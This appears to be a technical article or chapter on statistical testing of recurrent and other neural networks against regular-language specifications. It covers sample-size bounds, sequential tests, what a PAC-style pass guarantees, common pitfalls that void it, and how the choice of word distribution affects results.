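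To fix the sample size in advance, the tester has to know how wide the interval could be. Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that the Hoeffding, Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals are widest when half the samples are hits, although the Hoeffding width is constant until the interval reaches 0 or 1. For a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence, Budde and colleagues calculate 18,445 samples with Hoeffding and 9,701 with Clopper–Pearson. Even the smaller figure assumes that half the samples are hits, a proportion that a usable network will never come near.

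A tester can avoid planning for the worst possible μ by sampling in two steps. The first step uses part of γ to find a rough interval for μ, and the second computes the remaining sample size from the worst value in that interval. Budde and colleagues recommend considering this method when the tester fixes the precision in advance. For example, with a margin of 0.001 at γ = 0.05, Hoeffding's bound requires 1,844,440 words. If a first sample of 1,000 words contains one counterexample, the exact method puts μ below 0.006, using 0.025 of γ. If the tester cautiously assumes only that μ is below 0.01, the second sample needs about 50,000 words by the normal approximation.

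Meggendorfer and colleagues report savings of up to two orders of magnitude in experiments on Markov decision processes, in which an agent chooses actions with random outcomes. Some of the savings, however, come from knowing which transitions between states are possible. A tester who sees only an RNN's verdicts lacks this knowledge and can use only the better intervals.

Existing software often does worse than these methods. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default settings of statistical model checkers. For estimating a probability from a fixed number of samples, five of eight tools used a sound method, and three of those five used the Hoeffding bound. When the user specifies the precision instead, only two of ten tools used a sound method, and both used the Hoeffding bound.

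### Deciding while the words come in

Most of the unsound tools in the second group compute an interval after every sample and stop once it is narrow enough. The rule goes back to Chow and Robbins, who proved that its coverage approaches the stated confidence as the required margin goes to zero. For any nonzero margin, coverage can fall short because when sampling stops depends on the data. Replacing the Wald interval with Clopper–Pearson does not fix this problem. Budde and colleagues computed the resulting coverage for a margin of 0.05 and found that it drops below the stated 90% for some probabilities.

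A similar mistake is easy to make when testing an RNN. Suppose the tester plans 2,996 words for ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.05, finds one counterexample, and wonders whether μ might still be below ε. A test that allows one counterexample needs about 4,740 words, so the tester draws another 1,744 and passes the network if none of them is a counterexample. A network with μ = 0.001 can now pass with no counterexamples in the first sample (probability 0.050) or with one in the first sample and none in the second (probability 0.026). Its total chance of passing is 7.6%, above the 5% allowed. The larger test would have been valid if the tester had chosen it at the start.

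Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test is designed for making decisions while sampling is still under way. Aichernig and Schumi add it to FsCheck, a tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs, in *Statistical Model Checking Meets Property-Based Testing*. For an RNN, the tester chooses an acceptable violation probability θ₀ and a larger, unacceptable one θ₁. The tester also chooses α, the allowed chance of failing a network with μ = θ₀, and β, the allowed chance of passing one with μ = θ₁. The parameter β serves the same purpose as γ.

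The tester keeps a running sum that starts at zero. This sum is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better θ₁ explains the results so far than θ₀ does.

- A counterexample adds ln(θ₁/θ₀), a positive number.
- Any other word adds ln((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)), a small negative number.
- The network fails when the sum reaches ln((1 − β)/α), and passes when it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)).

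With θ₀ = 0.0001, θ₁ = 0.001 and α = β = 0.05, the network passes after 3,270 words if no counterexample turns up. A single counterexample delays the pass by about 2,560 words, and the network fails if two appear within the first 1,800 words. This gives the tester some tolerance for rare violations but adds a few hundred words to a clean run.

Aichernig and Schumi try the method on a software counter that ignores one increment in a hundred. They test whether it behaves like a correct counter with probability 0.95 or 0.9, setting both error probabilities to 0.01, and the test accepts 0.95. By Wald's formulas, 85 correct runs in a row are enough for that result.

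For values of μ between θ₀ and θ₁, the test may return either answer. Budde and colleagues consider the test sound if the user accepts this zone of indifference as the margin of error. A narrower zone requires more words. With θ₀ = 0.0005, θ₁ = 0.001, and the same α and β, Wald's approximation gives an average of about 17,000 words for a network with μ = 0.0005. A fixed-size binomial test with the same error limits would need roughly 31,500. Using Hoeffding's inequality to estimate μ to within 0.00025, which is close enough to tell the two values apart, would take 29.5 million. Nearly all of the saving comes from using the binomial distribution for small μ, since stopping early only reduces the number of words by a factor of about two.

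As θ₀ shrinks to zero, Wald's test becomes the clean-run test. A single counterexample then adds an infinite amount to the running total, so the network fails at once. A network with μ = 0 never produces a counterexample, so α can also be zero. With θ₁ = ε, each clean word adds ln(1 − ε), and the network passes when n·ln(1 − ε) falls to ln γ, which takes ln γ/ln(1 − ε) words.

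## What a pass guarantees, and when the guarantee fails

Khmelnitsky and colleagues prove that a network that passes the test is ε-approximately correct with probability at least 1 − γ. Their theorem does not justify concluding, when γ = 0.0005, that the network just tested is good with a probability of 99.95%.

For a given network, specification and word distribution, μ is fixed, and only the sampled words are random. The proof shows that a network with μ ≥ ε passes with probability at most γ over the random draw of n words.

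In *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis*, Chen, Lii and colleagues (2015) compare such a test to inspecting random items from a shipment and accepting the shipment if all of them are good. The bound limits how often a bad shipment passes inspection, but it does not give the share of accepted shipments that are bad, because that also depends on how often the supplier sends bad ones.

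Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 networks, of which ten are good (they have no counterexamples) and 990 are bad (they have μ = ε). At γ = 0.05, the ten good networks pass and so do about 50 of the bad ones, so about five in six passes are wrong. The theorem still holds, because each bad network had only a 5% chance of passing. At γ = 0.0005, about one bad network and twenty good ones would pass across two such batches.

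### The probability that this network is good

To put a probability on μ itself, the tester needs a prior distribution, which says how probable each value of μ was before the test. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, under which all values from 0 to 1 are equally probable. For a given μ, the probability of n clean words is (1 − μ)ⁿ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this factor and rescales the result, which gives μ the density (n + 1)(1 − μ)ⁿ. Integrating from ε to 1 gives

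P(μ > ε | n clean words) = (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹.

Under a uniform prior on the counterexample rate, the probability that the rate exceeds ε = 0.0005 after n = 15,202 sampled words with no counterexample is 0.9995¹⁵²⁰³ ≈ 0.0005. This is almost exactly the γ for which the zero-counterexample bound requires 15,202 words, so under this prior a pass does mean that the rate is at most ε with probability of about 1 − γ.

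The agreement depends on the prior, and the uniform prior is an odd description of a trained network. Before the test, it gives μ only a 0.05% chance of being below 0.0005 and a 50% chance of being above one half. It also makes the test look powerful, because under this prior a few words are enough to expose nearly all the bad networks. In the laboratory example, 99% of the networks are bad, and all the bad ones lie exactly at the tolerance. The probability that a network is bad after passing at γ = 0.0005 is then about 4.7%, nearly a hundred times γ.

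Priors can also produce too much confidence. Suppose the tester gives μ = 0 a prior probability of one half and spreads the other half uniformly over [0, 1]. After 15,202 clean words, the probability that the network has no counterexample is 15,203/15,204. The words alone cannot justify this confidence, since a network with μ = 10⁻⁹ would almost certainly have produced the same clean run. The confidence comes from the prior, which gave such tiny positive values almost no weight. Any report of such a probability should therefore include the prior.

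### What a pass leaves open

Inclusion can fail even when the report is correct. In a variant of the running example, A forbids the words that begin with twenty b's instead of ten, and R again accepts everything. With p = 0.1 and equally likely letters, μ = 0.45²⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. The network passes a test of 15,202 words about 99.8% of the time, and it passes a test of 16.6 million words, the number given by the published formula, about 15% of the time. These passes are correct, because μ is far below 0.0005. Yet R accepts infinitely many forbidden words, since twenty b's can be followed by anything, and anyone who knows the specification can write one down.

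The total number of violations can also be large. If μ is just under 0.0005, a million words from P contain about 500 counterexamples. Chen and colleagues, who test programs instead of networks, express their guarantee as a prediction that, with the stated confidence, another run of the same tester would find an error with probability below ε. The prediction applies only to words from the same source as the test.

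### Independent words

The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ is a product of n equal factors, one for each word. The argument assumes that the words are independent draws from P, that the network does not depend on them, and that the tester fixes n in advance.

A simple programming mistake can break independence. Suppose ten computers share a test and draw 1,520 words each, but all seed their random number generators identically. They all test the same 1,520 words. The log shows 15,200 clean words, but a network with μ = 0.0005 passes about 47% of the time.

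In the program verifier of Chen and colleagues, the samples are paths through a program, and the sampling method itself makes them dependent. A concolic tester runs the program, changes one branching decision on the path taken, and computes an input that leads down the new path, so each path depends on earlier ones. Chen and colleagues therefore treat a batch of k paths as one sample and restart the tester after every batch. This makes the batches independent, but the sample-size formula now gives the number of batches, so the test needs k times as many paths.

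Removing duplicates also breaks independence, but the effect depends on how the tester does it. If the tester keeps drawing from P until the sample has n different words, this takes at least n draws. A pass then requires the first n draws to contain no counterexamples, so a bad network still passes with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. However, the estimate of μ is wrong. In the original running example, 15,202 draws contain only about 5,900 different words, because short words repeat often. The counterexamples all have ten letters or more and rarely repeat, so about five of the 5,900 words are counterexamples. This gives a share of 0.0008, about two and a half times the true μ of 0.00034.

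Changing the generator so that it repeats words less often is riskier, because the words no longer come from P. Khmelnitsky and colleagues do this in one of their alternative samplers. The new generator may produce some counterexamples less often than P, so a run that finds none gives no bound on μ unless someone works out the new probabilities.

### A network that has seen the test

Developers who find a counterexample will usually want to retrain the network. If they test the retrained network on the same words, the bound no longer applies, because the network now depends on those words.

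In the extreme case, a network memorises the test. With ε = 0.0001 and γ = 0.05, the original running example requires about 30,000 test words, of which about ten are counterexamples. Suppose retraining teaches the network to reject exactly these counterexamples and keep accepting everything else it accepted before. The network is then certain to pass the old test, but μ has fallen only from 0.00034 to about 0.0003, which is still three times the tolerance. It would pass a test of 30,000 fresh words about once in 8,000 attempts.

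Retraining may instead teach the network the general rule. The network could pass a second run on the old words in either case, so every retrained network needs a fresh sample.

### Repeated runs and timers

Repeating the test until the network passes also voids the guarantee. At γ = 0.05, a network with μ = ε has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. When testing inclusion, there is no reason to repeat a failed run, since it has already produced a counterexample, but repeats can easily happen by accident, for instance when a script automatically reruns failed tests.

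A clean run does not need an n fixed in advance, so a timer can end it, as long as the tester recalculates the tolerance. Suppose a run stops after N clean words and the tester claims only that μ < ln(1/γ)/N. This claim is false only if N is at least ln(1/γ)/μ, which means the first ln(1/γ)/μ words were all clean. The probability of that is at most γ, whatever ended the run. If the timer stops the test after 3,000 words, the result at γ = 0.0005 is μ < 0.0025. A tester who kept the old tolerance and claimed μ < 0.0005 would pass a network with μ = 0.0005 about 22% of the time.

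Khmelnitsky and colleagues limited each check to ten minutes. In their 138 checks, the plain random test found 122 counterexamples and ran the network 286,063 times per check on average, or about 39.5 million times in total. The published formula requires 16.6 million words for a pass. If every word counts as one run of the network, at most two of the 16 checks without a counterexample can have reached that number, so the published theorem does not cover at least 14 of them. The zero-counterexample bound does cover any check that tested at least 15,202 words without finding a counterexample.

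If the tester sets a time limit for each *word* and skips words that exceed it, the long ones disappear from the sample. In the example with twenty b's, a limit that cuts off words of twenty letters or more would exclude every counterexample.

### Many checks at once

The parameter γ limits the error of a single check. For several checks, the union bound says that the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. For 138 checks at γ = 0.0005, this gives

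138 × 0.0005 = 0.069.

The chance that at least one bad network passes is therefore at most 6.9%. This bound holds even if the checks depend on one another, as they may here, since the 138 specifications belong to only 30 networks. If all 138 checks were independent and had μ = ε, the exact figure would be 6.7%, so allowing for dependence adds little.

The bound has to cover all 138 checks, because any of them could have ended without a counterexample. It would therefore be wrong to multiply 0.0005 by only the 16 that did.

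To keep the total error at 0.0005 across 138 checks, the tester can give each check a failure probability of 0.0005/138. This raises the number of words per check by 65%, from 15,202 to 25,056. The checks can share one sample, provided that all networks and specifications exist before the tester draws it. The same applies when developers choose among saved versions of a network. If they save 100 versions before the tester draws the sample, 24,412 words are enough to cover whichever one they pick.

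### Tests inside automaton learning

The number of tests that property-directed verification (PDV) needs is not known in advance. PDV learns an automaton H from the network R, and once L(H) ⊆ L(A) holds, it looks through random words for one that R accepts and H rejects. If it finds one, it revises H and eventually tests again. If it finds none, it reports that the property is satisfied.

This amounts to repeating the test until a hypothesis passes, and each test is another chance to let a bad network through. Every H that reaches the random test satisfies L(H) ⊆ L(A), so any counterexample to A is a word that R accepts and H rejects. If μ ≥ ε, each such H is therefore wrong on a randomly drawn word with probability at least ε. If each test could wrongly pass with probability 0.0005, a hundred tests could let a bad network through with probability 4.9%. This probability can approach 1 as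 the number of tests grows.

The remedy is to make each test stricter than the one before, which is what the ln 2 terms in PDV's sample size achieve. After i earlier tests, that size is

nᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/γ) + (i + 1) ln 2)

words. If the current H is wrong with probability at least ε, it passes with probability at most

(1 − ε)^(nᵢ) ≤ e^(−εnᵢ) = γ/2ⁱ⁺¹.

H depends on the words of earlier tests, but once those words are known, H is fixed and the new words are independent of it, so the bound holds whatever happened before. Adding the bounds for all possible tests gives γ/2 + γ/4 + γ/8 + … = γ, so the total probability of error is at most γ, however many tests the learner needs.

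The published proof for PDV, by Khmelnitsky and colleagues, transfers the guarantee for the last test from H to A, using L(H) ⊆ L(A). The transfer is correct, but the last test is last only because it passed, and the proof leaves out the chance of error in each earlier test. As printed, the algorithm uses the same ε and γ for every test. At the values used in the experiments, Hoeffding's bound gives a sample size so much larger than necessary that the gap in the proof has no practical effect. But the theorem covers all ε and γ between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.05, the printed formula gives eight words, and an H that is wrong half the time passes with probability 1/256. Over 14 tests of such hypotheses, the probability that at least one passes exceeds 0.05. Khmelnitsky and colleagues do use the increasing sample sizes in their implementation, but they present them as an optimisation. The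 theorem needs them, or another schedule whose failure probabilities sum to at most γ.

Yarullin and Obiedkov (2020) prove in *From Equivalence Queries to PAC Learning* that any such schedule works. They suggest giving the j-th test the share γ/(j(j + 1)) instead of halving γ each time. These shares also add up to γ but shrink much more slowly.

| Test | Halving, words | γ/(j(j + 1)), words |
|---|---|---|
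| 1st | 16,589 | 16,589 |
| 2nd | 17,975 | 18,786 |
| 10th | 29,065 | 24,603 |
| 100th | 153,832 | 33,643 |

The figures are the values of the two formulas at ε = γ = 0.0005, rounded up. Halving needs fewer words than the alternative for the second, third and fourth tests and more from the fifth on. If all of the first hundred tests use their full number of words, halving takes 8.5 million in total and the alternative 3.0 million. Yarullin and Obiedkov also show that when the number of tests is unknown, the total for k tests must grow at least as fast as k ln k, so no schedule can do fundamentally better than the alternative. If the tester knows that there will be at most k tests, equal shares of γ/k are best.

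In tests on a different learning problem, finding rules of the form "every object with these attributes also has those", the halving schedule needed about 91,000 queries on average and the alternative about 44,000. The tests used 80 randomly generated data sets. How much an automaton learner would save depends on how many hypotheses it goes through.

### Probably approximately correct

The two parameters come from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a theory Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A PAC learner sees random examples of an unknown set and has to describe the set. "Approximately" means that the description may be wrong on a new random example with probability at most ε. "Probably" means that the learner may fail to produce a description that accurate with probability at most δ, which corresponds to γ in this test.

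In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) connected this idea with learning by queries. Some algorithms identify a set exactly, but they need a teacher who can confirm a correct hypothesis or give a counterexample to a wrong one. A human expert often cannot do this. Angluin replaced the teacher with random examples and used the halving schedule to keep the total probability of error below δ.

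The plain random test of a network uses only the last step of such an algorithm. It involves no learning, because the specification replaces the hypothesis and never changes. The test also checks for only one kind of error, whereas a PAC learner must avoid both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

In one of Angluin's examples, the unknown set contains a single binary string of length n. With equivalence queries alone, exact identification can take 2ⁿ − 1 queries. The number of random examples needed for PAC learning grows only linearly with n, because if the string never appears in the sample, the learner may name any other unseen string. The answer is wrong, but both strings are probably so rare that it counts as approximately correct. A network with one rare counterexample passes the random test for the same reason.

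The halving schedule also works for objects other than words. Da Silva and Yovine apply it to trees in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, a work-in-progress paper dated November 2026. They want to extract grammars for nested languages, such as balanced brackets, which no DFA can describe. An earlier method looked for errors in the grammar by searching an RNN's internal states. Da Silva and Yovine instead generate random trees, turn them into words and give them to the network. Since this requires only the network's yes-or-no answers, it also works for transformers.

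Da Silva and Yovine tested a transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets, with ε = δ = 0.05, for which the first comparison needs 74 trees. The method extracted the correct grammar for balanced brackets. But the original learner treats every unbalanced word as rejected, without querying the network. When da Silva and Yovine queried the transformer on 78 unbalanced words during the same run, it accepted 33. A modified learner that uses these answers queried the transformer on 12,001 unbalanced words, of which it accepted 9,535. The PAC guarantee for the original learner does not cover these errors, because it applies to the comparison between the grammar and the network's answers after every answer on an unbalanced word has been replaced with "reject".

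Each accepted word proves that the transformer has not learned the language of balanced brackets. The acceptance rates of 42% and 79% are not estimates of its error rate, because the learner chose the words in response to earlier answers. As da Silva and Yovine point out, a PAC bound on the error rate would require a separate sample from a fixed distribution.

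## How the word distribution decides what is tested

The violation probability μ depends on the word distribution P as much as on the network. A tester can raise or lower μ by a factor of several hundred by changing only the generator's stopping probability or its letter probabilities, so the same network can count as approximately correct under one setting and fail under another.

### Stopping and letter probabilities

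For the running example (a network that accepts everything, and a rule against words that begin with ten b's), the violation probability is

μ = (p_b(1 − p))¹⁰,

where p_b is the probability of picking b. The last two columns of the table give the average effort needed to find the first counterexample.

| p | p_b | Mean word length | μ | Words drawn | Letters drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 9 | 0.00034 | 2,940 | 26,400 |
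| 0.01 | 0.5 | 99 | 0.00088 | 1,130 | 112,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.12 | 8 | 74 |

Even though the network misjudges every forbidden word, it is approximately correct at ε = 0.0005 in the first row, but not in the other two.

Lowering p to draw longer words does little to expose this fault. With equally likely letters, μ stays below 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098 however small p is, and each draw takes more network steps. The average number of letters up to the first counterexample is (1/p − 1)/μ, which is smallest at p = 1/10. Similarly, if the counterexamples are exactly the words that begin with some given m letters, the search takes the fewest letters at p = 1/m.

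Picking b more often exposes the fault almost at once but makes others harder to find. If the specification instead forbade words that begin with ten a's, a network that accepts everything would have μ = 0.09¹⁰ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ with p = 0.1 and p_b = 0.9.

The stopping probability p matters far more for faults in long words. If a network errs only on words of 100 letters or more, μ is at most the probability of drawing such a word, (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This bound is 0.000027 at p = 0.1 and 0.37 at p = 0.01. At p = 0.1, a test of 15,202 words contains an average of 0.4 words that long, and about two-thirds of such tests contain none.

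Once (1 − p)ᵐ falls below ε, the tester learns nothing about words of m letters or more from knowing that μ < ε. At ε = 0.0005, this happens at m = 73 for p = 0.1 and at m = 757 for p = 0.01. In the experiments of Khmelnitsky and colleagues, the plain random test found counterexamples that averaged 111 letters, which suggests that their generator used a p well below 0.1.

### Guarantees that every network meets

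The violation probability is a product of two factors:

μ = P(forbidden words) × (share of forbidden words that R accepts).

The share in the second factor weights each forbidden word by its probability under P. Only this factor depends on the network. If the first factor is already below ε, every network is ε-approximately correct, so the guarantee can be given without sampling any words and provides no information about the particular network.

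The tester can compute the first factor exactly from the specification. For each state s of A, let x_s be the probability that the generator, continuing from s, produces a forbidden word. Then

x_s = p·r_s + (1 − p)·Σ p_a·x_δ(s,a), summed over all letters a,

where r_s is 1 if s is non-final and 0 if it is final. This gives one linear equation per state, and the value for the initial state is P(forbidden words). A computer solves such a system in moments for an automaton with a few hundred states.

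Larger alphabets make empty guarantees more likely. *MLRegTest* (van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark of 1,800 regular languages for measuring how well neural networks learn to classify strings. One family of its languages forbids a run of k a's, with k = 2, 4 or 6 and alphabets of 4, 16 or 64 letters. With p = 0.1 and equally likely letters, two a's in a row appear in 29% of words drawn from a 4-letter alphabet and 0.19% of words drawn from a 64-letter one. Four a's in a row appear in only about 4 × 10⁻⁷ of words drawn from the 64-letter alphabet, so more than 99% of tests of that rule with 15,202 words would contain no forbidden word.

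If the first factor is above ε, a pass bounds the share of forbidden words that the network accepts by

ε / P(forbidden words).

For the XML specification with two tag names, where 63% of draws are forbidden, ε = 0.0005 allows the network to accept at most 0.08% of the forbidden draws. For the rule against two a's over 64 letters, the same ε allows it to accept up to 26% of them, and a tester might not want to call such a network correct.

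It is often clearer to set the tolerance on this share directly. To show that the network accepts fewer than 1% of forbidden words, with γ = 0.05, the tester needs 300 forbidden words and no acceptance among them. In the running example with p = 0.1, the generator has to produce about 880,000 words to supply them, but the DFA filters out all the others and the network runs only 300 times. (A generator can also produce forbidden words directly, a method that the next section covers.)

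### Robustness around a single word

The published definition of adversarial robustness has the same problem. Khmelnitsky and colleagues call a network ε-adversarially robust around a set L of words that it accepts if

P(N_r(L) \ L(R)) < ε,

where N_r(L) contains every word within distance r of L. The probability on the left is the chance that a draw from P is close to L and the network rejects it.

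Suppose L contains a single word of 50 letters and the distance is the Hamming distance, which is infinite between words of different lengths. All neighbours then have 50 letters, so their total probability is at most the probability of drawing a word of that length, (1 − p)⁵⁰p, where p is the stopping probability. This bound peaks at 0.0073, when p = 1/51. At ε = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, every network therefore meets the definition, even one that rejects all the neighbours. The same is true for any single word of 37 letters or more, whatever the value of p, and the words in the experiments had 50 to 500 letters.

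The true probability is far smaller, because a neighbour must match most of the word's letters as well as its length. Over the alphabet {a, b}, a 50-letter word has 2,369,936 neighbours within Hamming distance 5 (including itself), out of about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ words of that length. With equally likely letters and the most favourable p, the generator would produce a neighbour about once in 65 billion draws.

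The experiments avoided this problem because they did not draw test words from P. One version of the random test changed the given word at random within the allowed distance. Another built an automaton for the neighbourhood and drew uniformly from the words of a given length that it accepts. Both make the test meaningful, but they bound the violation probability under a new distribution Q on the neighbourhood, while the published lemma is about P.

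The choice of Q can also change the verdict. Suppose a network rejects all 50 words that differ from the given word in exactly one letter and accepts the other neighbours up to distance 5. Under uniform sampling, its violation probability is 50/2,369,936 ≈ 0.00002, so it counts as robust at ε = 0.01. About 89% of the neighbours have exactly five changes, so uniform sampling rarely tests smaller ones. If the sampler first picks the number of changes, from 0 to 5 with equal probability, the same network has a violation probability of one sixth and no longer counts as robust. The second sampler is usually the better choice for robustness, since a robust network should tolerate the smallest changes most reliably.

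### Using the result for another distribution

A network that passes under P may later receive words from a different distribution Q. Write μ_P and μ_Q for its violation probabilities under the two. If there is a constant c such that Q(w) ≤ cP(w) for every word w, then adding up the probabilities of all counterexamples gives

μ_Q ≤ c·μ_P.

If Q(w) ≤ cP(w) for every forbidden word w, then a guarantee that μ_P < ε also guarantees that μ_Q < cε. The inequality only needs to hold for forbidden words because only they can be counterexamples.

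Take two generators with the same letter probabilities, stopping probability p in the test and q in use. For a word of m letters, the letter probabilities cancel, and

Q(w)/P(w) = (q/p)·((1 − q)/(1 − p))ᵐ.

If q is larger than p, the words in use are shorter on average than the test words. The ratio then falls as the word length m grows, so it reaches its maximum, c = q/p, at the empty word. A test at p = 0.01 and ε = 0.0005 therefore guarantees μ_Q < 0.005 for use at q = 0.1. To guarantee μ_Q < 0.0005, the tester has to set ε = 0.00005, which requires about 152,000 test words at γ = 0.0005.

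Knowing the specification can lower the constant. In the running example, every forbidden word has at least ten letters, so the ratio is at most 10 × (0.9/0.99)¹⁰ ≈ 3.9. The ratio equals this bound when the network's only counterexample is the word of ten b's.

If q is smaller than p, the ratio grows without limit as words get longer, so no finite c bounds it. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, words of 100 letters or more are 13,780 times as probable in use as in the test. Limiting the length of the input restores a guarantee. If the application rejects words of more than 50 letters, the ratio for the remaining words is at most 0.1 × 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 11.7.

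A small mismatch is manageable without such a limit. Suppose the tester used p = 0.1 and the true value is q = 0.09, so that words average about ten letters instead of nine. A word of up to 80 letters is then at most 2.2 times as likely in use as in testing. Longer words have a total probability of 0.00048 in use. Even if all of them are counterexamples, μ_Q < 2.2 × 0.0005 + 0.00048, or about 0.0016.

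Changes in the letter probabilities are harder to absorb. If p_a and q_a are the probabilities of letter a in the test and in use, a finite c exists for all words only if

(1 − q)·q_a ≤ (1 − p)·p_a for every letter a.

The ratio of a word's probability in use to its probability in the test is bounded only if, at each step, the probability of continuing with any given letter is no higher in use than in the test. Otherwise, the ratio grows without limit for long words that repeat a single letter. If the stopping probabilities are equal, any difference in the letter probabilities breaks this condition. Even with a stopping probability of 0.01 in the test and 0.1 in use, and two equally likely letters in the test, neither letter may have a probability above 0.55 in use.

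### Easy and hard strings in trained networks

Results for trained networks also depend on the test strings, as they do in these examples with invented faults. Van der Poel and colleagues trained 21,600 networks on strings of 20 to 29 letters, half inside the language and half outside. They tested each network on short strings of the same lengths and on long strings of 31 to 50 letters. For each length range, one test set contained random strings and another contained border pairs, each with one string in the language and one outside it that differ by a single edit. The table gives average accuracy, and guessing would score 0.5.

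| Test strings | Simple RNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short random | 0.948 | 0.976 | 0.947 |
| Long random | 0.850 | 0.966 | 0.911 |
| Short border | 0.714 | 0.845 | 0.748 |
| Long border | 0.662 | 0.846 | 0.713 |

Over all networks, including transformers, the published average accuracies are 0.944, 0.888, 0.781 and 0.734, though the published figures by network type do not average exactly to these. On short strings, the error rate is 5.6% for random strings and 21.9% for border pairs. Van der Poel and colleagues conclude that good results on random test data "can mislead researchers" into thinking that a network has learned the rule.

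A likely reason is that random strings outside the language often break the rule several times. With a four-letter alphabet, a random string of 25 letters contains 1.5 pairs of adjacent a's on average, so a network that fails to detect one pair may still detect another. A string one edit away from the language usually contains only one such pair.

The figures are limited evidence about inclusion because accuracy counts wrong rejections as well as wrong acceptances, and the averages include networks trained on only 1,000 strings. But even the random test sets take half their strings from outside the language. A generator that draws letters independently may produce almost no such strings, for example when a string must contain four a's in a row to be outside the language and the alphabet has 64 letters. Testing on its output would make the networks look even better.

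In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) looked at which strings the networks get wrong. They considered uniformly drawn negative examples too easy for many languages, because such strings barely resemble the positive ones. They therefore made about half of their negative examples by editing positive ones, mostly with few edits. They trained the networks on strings of up to 40 letters and tested them on strings of up to 500.

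In Cycle Navigation, one of the regular languages tested, each string is a sequence of moves around a circle of five positions followed by a digit for the final position. The best simple RNN, LSTM and transformer all reached an accuracy of only 0.93. The hardest examples were strings with the right format and the wrong digit. Larger models, more training data and more examples of this kind did not fix the problem.

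If the specification is the language itself, a string with the right format and a wrong digit is a counterexample when the network accepts it. With p = 0.1 and eight equally likely letters, such strings make up 6.8% of draws, but nearly 99% of them have fewer than five letters. Those with 20 or more letters have a total probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹¹. The random test would find the fault only if the network also makes this mistake on very short strings.

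How hard border strings are depends on the network. On two other regular languages, Butoi and colleagues found that the transformer did worst on negative strings one or two edits from the language, while the simple RNN and the LSTM were almost perfect. The averages in *MLRegTest* therefore do not predict how a particular network will do.

Networks can also fail on words longer than those they were trained on. Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026), in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, trained networks on sequences of 1 to 40 letters for 21 regular-language tasks and tested them on sequences of 41 to 500 letters. The LSTM averaged 100% on 15 tasks and the simple RNN on 10. But the LSTM scored 60.3% on a version of Cycle Navigation that asks only for the final position, where the simple RNN scored 100%. On a task whose answer depends only on the first letter, the LSTM scored 100%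 and the simple RNN 61.4%. This task resembles the running example, in which the network has to remember how a word began. At p = 0.1, only 1.3% of draws have more than 40 letters, so a random test would include few words of the lengths at which these failures occurred.

*RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages* (2025), which concerns sets of infinite words, reports two tasks on which networks reached perfect accuracy on data like their training data without learning the language. On one of these tasks, accuracy later fell from 100% to 50% on validation sequences of length 512. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (2026) criticises an evaluation that scored a string-generating network on only the 25 most frequent strings of each language. The comment instead evaluated the network on all strings of n a's followed by n b's, for n from 1 to 1,000,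 and found substantial gaps between the network and the Bayesian model it had seemed to match.

### Choosing the distribution

Khmelnitsky and colleagues write that the distribution "somehow also has to take into account" both the network and the specification. They give no rule for doing this, and no single distribution suits every purpose.

If the tester wants to know how often violations will occur in service, P should match the words the network will receive. Under such a usage profile, ε is the violation rate that users would see. Independent letters are often a poor model of real input. For the XML example, with p = 0.1 and four equally likely tags, only about 1.1% of draws are properly nested documents with a single outermost element, and 89% of these consist of one opening tag and its closing tag. Users would mostly send longer documents, some with a missing tag, so a generator should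 build documents and then introduce such errors. Drawing at random from a log of past inputs is simpler, but the test can then never include a word missing from the log.

The training distribution is convenient for testing because its generator already exists. Khmelnitsky and colleagues used the same kind of generator for training words and for the random test in their experiments on random automata. Such a test measures how well the network learned the kind of data it was trained on. It can still find faults, since they required only 95% accuracy on the training set, which allows an error rate a hundred times their ε. But it is a weak test of strings that were rare in training, where many of the benchmark failures occurred.

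A stress distribution concentrates on difficult words, such as long words or those near the boundary of the specification. A pass then supports a stronger claim about those words, but μ no longer estimates the violation rate in service. *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (2026) applies stress tests to regular expressions written by language models, but only after they pass a set of hidden test strings. The stress tests use strings aimed at the boundary of the language. The same order makes sense for a network, because there is little point in probing the boundary while ordinary words still produce counterexamples.

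It is hard to tell from the generator's parameters alone why one distribution is more difficult than another. In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) give the example of a generator that chooses between two kinds of string. Changing the probability of choosing each kind changes both how often it appears and the average string length. To separate such effects, they generate training sets that contain a chosen feature an exact number of times. When they did this in one set of experiments, the apparent relation between the number of examples and performance reversed.

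A simple precaution for a random test is to draw a fixed number of words at each length. Pert and colleagues used 512 per length. If none of 512 words drawn from a fixed distribution at one length is a counterexample, the violation probability at that length is below 0.6% at γ = 0.05. Covering every length from 41 to 500 this way takes 235,520 words.

The tester can check every short word and sample only the longer ones. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that sampled test strings may miss improbable ones, and uses all strings up to a length limit, weighted by their probabilities. Over two letters, there are 8,191 words of at most 12 letters, and with p = 0.1 they make up 74.6% of draws. If the tester checks them all and finds no counterexample, only the longer words, which make up the other 25.4%, need sampling. At ε = γ = 0.0005,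 that takes 3,865 sampled words. The total of 12,056 network runs is below the 15,202 of the plain test, though the longer words raise the number of network steps by about 28%. In return, the tester knows for certain that no word of at most 12 letters is a counterexample.

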